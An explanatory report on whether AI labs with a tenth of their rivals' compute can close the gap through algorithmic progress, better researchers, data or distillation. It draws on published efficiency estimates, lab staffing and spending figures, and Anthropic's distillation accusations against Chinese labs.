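*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for compute. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training halved about every eight months, a gain of about threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

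*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about sixfold by a different route. It uses three of Meta's Llama families to measure *k*, the rate at which capability rises with the logarithm of compute when the training recipe stays the same. It then attributes the rest of the frontier's yearly rise, Δ*b*, to better methods:

$$\text{yearly gain} = e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

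The answer depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama families imply a four- to fivefold gain, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Estimates overall range from 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute to date. The median efficiency gain across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected a gain of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

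At the other extreme, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. The figure comes from new models trained with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, while MIRI included it in years when reasoning training brought large gains. MIRI also looked only at the most efficient models at each level, which improve faster than frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly found a gain of about ninefold instead of sixfold when it followed the most efficient models. The experiments on Patel's website were probably too small to benefit from some of the improvements. Developers' tuning for benchmarks could also inflate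 the estimates from recent models.

Anson Ho, the first author of two of these papers, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that his best guess for the gain was around tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One of his examples suggests a slower gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge.

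Ho finds it hard to explain his estimate of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better data. Some of it may also come from leaving out the compute that larger models used to write training text, as with Microsoft's Phi models.

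If compute efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, the time it takes to save a factor of ten is:

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln a} \text{ years}$$

| Source | Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Anson Ho's guess, Epoch AI | 10× | 1 year |
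| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |

### Why shared progress does not close the gap

The times in the table show when a lab could match a model trained today with ten times as much compute, not when it would catch up with the lab that trained that model. Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵. If both adopt methods that are three times as efficient, their runs are equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods, and the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten.

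To catch up, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. If its efficiency improved sixfold a year and the leader's only threefold, the follower would halve the gap each year and close it in 3.3 years, provided the ratio of their chips stayed the same. It would also have to keep its methods secret from the leader throughout, whereas DeepSeek published its methods.

Faster shared progress shortens the lag in months. In the simple model from the previous section, the lag for a tenfold gap falls from 11 months to about nine if everyone's efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold. At MIRI's rates, the lag is five to seven months, close to the four to seven months in most recent measurements. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because MIRI's rates may already include the benefits of copying. The model that reaches a given level with the least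 compute may come from a follower that learned from the leaders.

### Inventing faster and copying faster

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho asked whether labs with a tenth of the compute could gain such an advantage. These labs have some reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, because they are short of chips and would lose less from a failed training run than a leading lab would.

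But Ho thinks labs with more chips are likely to invent better algorithms faster, because they can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. He points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute, so this record only suggests that having more chips helped. Both companies also had unusually strong research teams, which could explain their record too.

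Copying is a more plausible way to keep up. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. By Ho's reading of a published graph, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% to AlphaFold's 90.2%, and he estimates that it took about half as much training compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1.

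Methods spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and the leading labs can learn from these too. They may even benefit more than other labs, because labs with open-weight models often publish their methods, while the leaders keep many of theirs secret. The Decoder reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, declined to describe his new company's ideas because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

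Copying also takes time. Ho notes that even a lab that learned everything about a rival's model the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. He cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. He admits that this is not directly comparable, but it hardly suggests a benefit large enough to offset a tenfold gap.

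Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully make up for the shortfall, though he doesn't rule it out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. He calls his evidence "pretty limited". His main point, that both sides can invent and copy algorithms, is convincing, but he is less convincing on how much copying saves, which nobody has measured well.

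### Improvements that save more at larger scale

Some algorithmic improvements save the same fraction of compute in every training run, while others save a larger fraction as the run gets larger. The second kind favours labs with a lot of compute, even if every lab adopts them on the same day.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual algorithmic improvements save. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

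The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target error fell. A Transformer without several of the refinements made since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, which suggests those refinements help small and large runs about equally.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, all the improvements since the LSTM reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training data contributes 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the saving in logarithmic terms, and they are the only improvements in the total whose effect depends on scale. At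 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could be only about 20-fold. Small developers therefore gained far less from a decade of algorithmic progress than large ones did.

Epoch AI's February essay puts the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs at 6.3-fold for 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold for 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage therefore grows about 2.6 times for every tenfold rise in compute. By these figures, once two labs had both switched to Transformers, a tenfold lead in compute was worth as much as a 26-fold lead had been with LSTMs.

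This result depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 models. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have performed better. The study ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear whether newer improvements follow the same pattern. All the leading labs already use Transformers, so scale dependence can widen the gap further only if it applies to the methods they adopt next. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that enlarging a model during training saved more compute in larger runs, up to 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. It also cites scaling laws that predict a growing advantage for mixture-of-experts models, but says that savings more commonly stay constant with scale.

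*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were making their runs larger every year. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, and academic labs already do this to some extent. If so, a long shortage of chips could lead labs to find improvements that do not appear in Gundlach and colleagues' history.

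### What it costs to find an improvement

Many published algorithmic improvements took little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in the original papers used. The experiments for the first Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could do in 28 hours. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than eight H100s.

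Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But the compute used to develop algorithmic innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter that needed almost none. If that growth continues, he expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

His method also misses much of the compute that goes into research. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often do the large-scale tests later. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed labs. It therefore shows that demonstrating a good idea can take little compute, but not how much compute a lab has to use before it knows which ideas are good.

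Company accounts give a better idea of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of released models' final training runs with the company's total spending on compute for research and training. The last column below shows the remaining spending divided by the cost of the final runs.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
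|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on work other than its final runs, 24 times as much as Z.AI, so it could pay for many more failed attempts. The final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

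### What a follower can skip

A rival that knew exactly how to build OpenAI's models could have repeated the final training runs of 2024 for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute. In theory, perfect copying would therefore almost make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Real followers do not come close to that. If they could skip most experiments, they should spend a much larger share of their total on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, but about 40% of its final-run spending comes from a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, though this is probably too low because total spending still includes research on those models. Z.AI's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

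A lab that follows the leaders can skip much of the search for a promising direction, as DeepSeek did with reasoning training, and can use a published design without testing dozens of alternatives. The leaders' failures are harder to learn from, because labs have little reason to reveal them.

A follower still has to pay for its own final run, make the method work with its own data, chips and software, and test it at increasing sizes. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A lab with few chips can run fewer of the large tests needed to tell these ideas from the useful ones.

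### Does scale matter less than it did?

Some researchers think returns to scale are running out, which would make a shortage of chips less of a handicap. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Her examples include Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters.

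Hooker's examples are good evidence that methods have improved. But because they compare newer models with older ones, they do not show that a lab using the newer methods would gain nothing from more compute. They also overstate the reduction in compute, since parameter counts don't include how much text a model trained on.

Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In his view, adding compute and data no longer guarantees progress.

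Diminishing returns to compute do not by themselves help a lab with few chips. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, a lab with ten times its rival's compute keeps the same lead however large the runs become. Followers would catch up if the leaders stopped scaling because the next step cost too much, or if more compute stopped helping at all. Scaling has become expensive. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much training compute as the model before.

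Neither had happened by late 2026. The frontier has risen faster since April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which supports Sutskever's view that new ideas matter. Anson Ho also observed in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But the leading labs kept adding to their stocks of chips, so these gains do not show that chips matter less.

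The ranking of labs is a more direct test. If better algorithms had made up for fewer chips, a lab with few chips should have led at some point in 2026, and none did.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has not tested his claim yet. It had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper by August 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). It had also raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July, and secured priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. With that much money and access to chips, even a leading model from the company would be weak evidence that a lab can lead with few chips.

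## Can better researchers make up for fewer chips?

Better researchers can make up for some missing chips, but nobody has measured how many. The only statistical study of leading labs' staff and compute gives opposite answers depending on how it counts compute. Labs with the most chips also tend to attract the best researchers and will be able to run more AI systems that do research.

### Substitutes or complements?

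Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can readily replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Researchers can substitute for the compute used in experiments by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, researchers and compute are complements, and extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

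The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Values above 1 mean that researchers and compute are substitutes, and values below 1 mean that they are complements. At 0, labs need the two in fixed proportions. The usual formula for the research effort *F* that a lab gets from research compute *K* and researchers *L* is:

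$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight of compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute is about two thirds of labs' research spending, so the table uses γ = 2/3.

| σ | Gain in research effort from doubling staff, with the same compute | Staff needed to match a rival with ten times the research compute |
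|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | impossible |
| 0.5 | 20% | impossible |
| 1 | 26% | 100 times the rival's |
| 2.58 | 30% | 4.5 times the rival's |

Doubling the staff gives similar gains in the last three rows, but the elasticity matters a lot to a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute. If the elasticity is 2.58, the lab could match its rival by having 4.5 times as many researchers, or researchers who each get 4.5 times as much done. If it is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would produce only 15% of the rival's research effort.

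Matching the rival's research would still leave the smaller lab with a final training run a tenth of the size.

### The staff and compute of four labs

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that people debating this question had used estimates from manufacturing because they had none from AI labs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how well researchers can substitute for compute in AI research. They collected yearly figures on headcount, wages, compute and compute prices for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations.

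The first version of their model treats compute itself as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years, and labs used so much more of it per researcher that σ comes out at 2.58. By this estimate, researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

The second version counts the experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive even though compute became cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

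The table shows both estimates and some of Whitfill and Wu's checks. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data.

| Data used | Compute as the input | Large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All four labs | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

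Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version's estimate changed to 0.89, which crosses the line between substitutes and complements.

Data from four labs cannot show which version is right, because labs grew, models grew and compute became cheaper in the same years. The 27 observations therefore contain little more information than a few trends. Separating the explanations would require data from labs that faced different prices or hired at different rates while training models of similar size.

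The figures for research compute are also very weak. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. A lab's number of large experiments is its research compute divided by its training compute, so the second version assumes that this number never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make its estimate badly wrong. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would not affect the second version's estimate if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

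Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the second version. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of labs' training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This is a weak test, since they also used training compute to calculate research compute.

Both researchers also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which called their earlier findings inconclusive a year later. The paper proposes that labs randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. No lab has published such results.

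### How a good researcher saves compute

Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, so their study is about having more researchers rather than better ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Their second version suggests that better researchers could help by learning as much from smaller tests. If a lab can predict how an idea will work in its largest model from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand such tests with the compute of one full-size run. A lab with a tenth of a rival's research compute could run as many useful tests as the rival if its researchers learned as much from tests a tenth of the size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists other ways around a shortage, including approaches that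 rely less on compute and improvements that need no experiments.

Even skilled researchers need large tests if an idea behaves differently at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's finding that many innovations needed only a few chips may not conflict with this, because he counted only the experiments in the original papers. Good researchers probably save more compute in finding ideas than in proving that those ideas work at full scale.

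### Where researchers go

Even if talent can replace chips, a lab with few chips benefits only if its researchers are better than its rivals', and there is little reason to expect that. Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, because they can pay enormous sums and often hire researchers away from other labs, as Meta did in 2025.

American labs also seem to pay more for junior staff. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch says the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power, but its dollar figures for DeepSeek imply about seven yuan to the dollar, which is close to the market exchange rate. Since prices are lower in China, the difference in what the salaries can buy is probably less than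 twofold.

A lab with few chips may still be able to afford researchers. A hundred researchers at $350,000 each cost $35 million a year, about the same as renting the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. Hiring could be a sensible choice for a lab that has money but cannot buy chips, although competing for the most famous researchers is much harder.

Researchers also want enough compute to test their ideas. Many have left universities, which have few chips, for companies that have many, although the companies also pay better. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the French lab Mistral, and xAI lost most of its co-founders despite its chips. But the labs with the most compute keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Epoch AI figures showing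 that total staff at the frontier labs increased two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a strong team can do well without the highest pay or the most chips. Epoch AI sees great research taste in DeepSeek's inventions, such as latent attention and GRPO. But outsiders judge DeepSeek's researchers largely by the models they produce, so explaining those models by the researchers' talent is somewhat circular. And however talented its researchers are, DeepSeek has not led the field and has asked for more compute.

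### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, looks at first like a direct test of whether talent can make up for fewer chips. In 2025, when SSI had about 20 employees, investors put about $2 billion into it, mainly because of Sutskever, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. He told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one his former colleagues at OpenAI were on. The company planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

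That plan seems to have changed. In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said SSI would release its first model that month, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had tried a new model whose release would be the most important of the year. He didn't name the model, and his firm owns part of SSI, so this is very weak evidence. In *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Globes also expected a release soon. SSI doesn't seem to have released a model by early December, when *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

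Without a released model, nobody outside SSI can judge whether its researchers are making up for its smaller stock of chips. The company was built around the idea that research matters more than scale, but it apparently does not expect talent alone to be enough. It said that Nvidia's investment in July would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes puts the total SSI has raised at $7 billion, a little less than FutureSearch's figure. If SSI spent all of that on compute in a single year, it would spend 14% of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

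### Chips that do research

AI systems that do research let a lab use chips for research labour. The lab can run many copies of a model to write code, set up experiments and analyse the results. The number of copies depends on how many chips it can spare and how much computing each copy needs, so a lab with ten times as many spare chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model.

Suppose two labs have 1,000 researchers each. Lab A's researchers are three times as productive as Lab B's, but Lab A has fewer chips and can run only 1,000 AI workers, while Lab B can run 10,000. If each AI worker does a tenth as much as a Lab B researcher, Lab A still does more research, with the equivalent of 3,100 Lab B researchers to Lab B's 2,000. Once each AI worker does as much as a Lab B researcher, Lab B does more, with the equivalent of 11,000 to Lab A's 4,000.

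The example assumes that a shortage of labour limits research. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits it instead, the extra AI workers achieve less, but the larger lab can also run more experiments. So once AI does most of the research, the lab with more chips has the advantage whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements.

Human talent could remain valuable for some time before then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI improves, each chip does more research and fewer tasks need a human, but the remaining human tasks can delay everything else. A small lab with people unusually good at those tasks would keep some of its advantage. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which its author acknowledges could also slow progress.

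Labs report large gains from AI already, though mostly by their own measures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of them:

| Source | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | roughly 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic's count of code merged per engineer per day | roughly 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |

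Writing more code does not necessarily produce more research. In tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they usually failed at complex debugging. AI may also help most with work whose results take little computing power to check, such as making existing models run faster, whereas checking a new model design can require a large training run.

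*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that each one-point rise in the ECI has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each point would have to raise productivity by more than about 15%. The paper also estimates that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 ECI points, which at 9% a point makes research about 1.5 times as productive. Research would have to become twice as productive just for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. The paper finds that the productivity gain per point has been growing, so the acceleration could become self-sustaining later.

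The compute gap could matter more well before that happens. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about 8 ECI points behind the frontier. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a leader using its own models for research would be about twice as productive as a follower limited to models 8 points weaker, even with the same number of chips and equally good researchers. This is a rough calculation from self-reported gains, and no lab has published how much compute it uses to run AI researchers. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

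Followers can reduce this disadvantage by paying to use the leaders' models for their own research. They would lose that option if the leaders kept their most capable models for themselves or for selected customers.

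## Can better data, or a rival's outputs, make up for fewer chips?

Better data saves compute, but labs with many chips can choose, buy or make the same data, so it seldom brings a smaller lab closer to them. A stronger rival's outputs are the exception, because they help trailing labs much more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that they narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. The evidence is patchy but mostly consistent with this.

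### Choosing better text

If better-chosen text lets a model of the same size perform as well after training on half as many tokens, it halves the pre-training compute. Labs improve their text by removing duplicates and junk, adding more of the text models learn well from, and rewriting weak material. Anson Ho suspects that this work accounts for much of the yearly gain in compute efficiency.

Improving text takes compute too. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert writes that labs mostly use model outputs to process and refine existing data, using a lot of compute to produce a few good tokens. His team at the Allen Institute for AI used millions of GPU-hours, many of them on a government supercomputer, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, although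 on different chips.

A lab with more chips can refine more text and test more mixtures of it. It can also copy any recipe for preparing text that a smaller lab publishes, so the smaller lab can lose an advantage in text the same way it can lose one in algorithms.

### Paying experts and building practice environments

Labs pay experts to write and grade tasks for reinforcement learning, and they build environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice. An environment might contain a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. Lambert writes in his later post *How distillation is used today* that finding the tasks is often the hardest part, especially tasks with carefully designed environments.

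Labs seldom publish what they spend on this work, but Meta's spending can be roughly estimated. In May 2026 it assigned 3,000 engineers to creating tasks. If each earns $350,000, about what junior researchers get at OpenAI and Anthropic, they cost just over $1 billion a year. That is almost five times what Z.AI spent on research and training compute in the year to June 2025, but less than 1% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. At DeepSeek's salaries, 3,000 engineers would cost $300 million to $600 million a year. Lower wages reduce a Chinese lab's disadvantage, but Meta can still afford far more of this data than Z.AI can.

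Reinforcement learning environments are also of little use without chips. Interconnects notes that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts at the tasks. These attempts must come from the model being trained, so a lab cannot substitute another model's answers. A lab that buys twice as many environments needs roughly twice the compute to use them as thoroughly.

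### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects questions in the area where the student is weak and has the teacher answer them, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer then discards wrong or poor answers and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pre-training but with far less text. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

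NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, includes one small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

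Distillation also has a narrower technical meaning, in which the student learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The two versions minimise different errors:

$$E_{\text{full}} = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln p_S(v), \qquad E_{\text{output}} = -\ln p_S(y)$$

Here *p_T*(*v*) and *p_S*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token *v*, and *y* is the token the teacher generated. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 30%. The student learns from both probabilities in the full version, but only from the word the teacher generated in the output version.

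Lambert points out that companies do not give customers the information needed for the full version of distillation. But a lab can use it with its own models, and the labs with the most chips have the strongest teacher models. Epoch AI thinks a rival with only outside access could hardly copy the way Meta trained Maverick alongside the larger Behemoth, because the smaller model trains on as much data as the larger one.

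### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI puts the total at about 4 billion tokens. Epoch says the smaller models learned from R1's full probabilities for each next token, but DeepSeek's paper describes training only on the written examples. The results are therefore relevant to what an outsider could do with only a rival's written outputs.

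The scores below come from Epoch's essay. The compute column compares each student's estimated pre-training compute (6*ND*) with V3's, assuming that every student's base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the maximum Alibaba gives for Qwen2.5.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute, compared with V3 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | the same | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
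| 32B student | 32 billion | about the same | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | about half | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | about a quarter | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | about a twentieth | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch found that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than undistilled models with the same GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less than those with the same MATH scores. These results differ so much that neither test is a reliable measure of the savings on its own.

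The students look less impressive when compared with R1, their teacher. The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters, but its pre-training took about as much compute as R1's. A student with a tenth of that compute would fall between the last two rows of the table, with roughly 30–55% on AIME and 35–50% on GPQA, far below R1. These estimates may understate what a determined follower could achieve, because DeepSeek did not train the students themselves with reinforcement learning.

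### How much compute distillation saves on a wider range of tests

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens as they did. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on how much distillation helped, because other improvements probably helped too. The figure also leaves out the GPU-hours that Lambert's team used to make synthetic data.

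Epoch infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are often much worse at recalling knowledge, and Epoch warns that distilled models may be better fitted to particular benchmarks than to work in general. Epoch would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same breadth of skills.

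Based on this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. As a rough check, the simple model of lags puts a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute about 11 months behind. If distillation makes that lab's compute three times as effective, the predicted lag falls to just under six months, which is within the range of four to seven months in most recent measurements.

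The check cannot show that distillation is the reason, since copied ideas or good engineering would also shorten the lag. It does suggest that Epoch's figure of "several times" is about right for all of the followers' gains combined, so distillation alone probably saves less.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, in violation of the company's terms of service. A second report in September named seven Chinese labs. The September counts below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request and Claude's answer.

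| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Main skills targeted, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic work, coding, computer use, vision | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | accused again |
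| Alibaba | not named | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.AI | not named | – | over 3.4 million, June and July |

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation is behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation to the US Commerce Department as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

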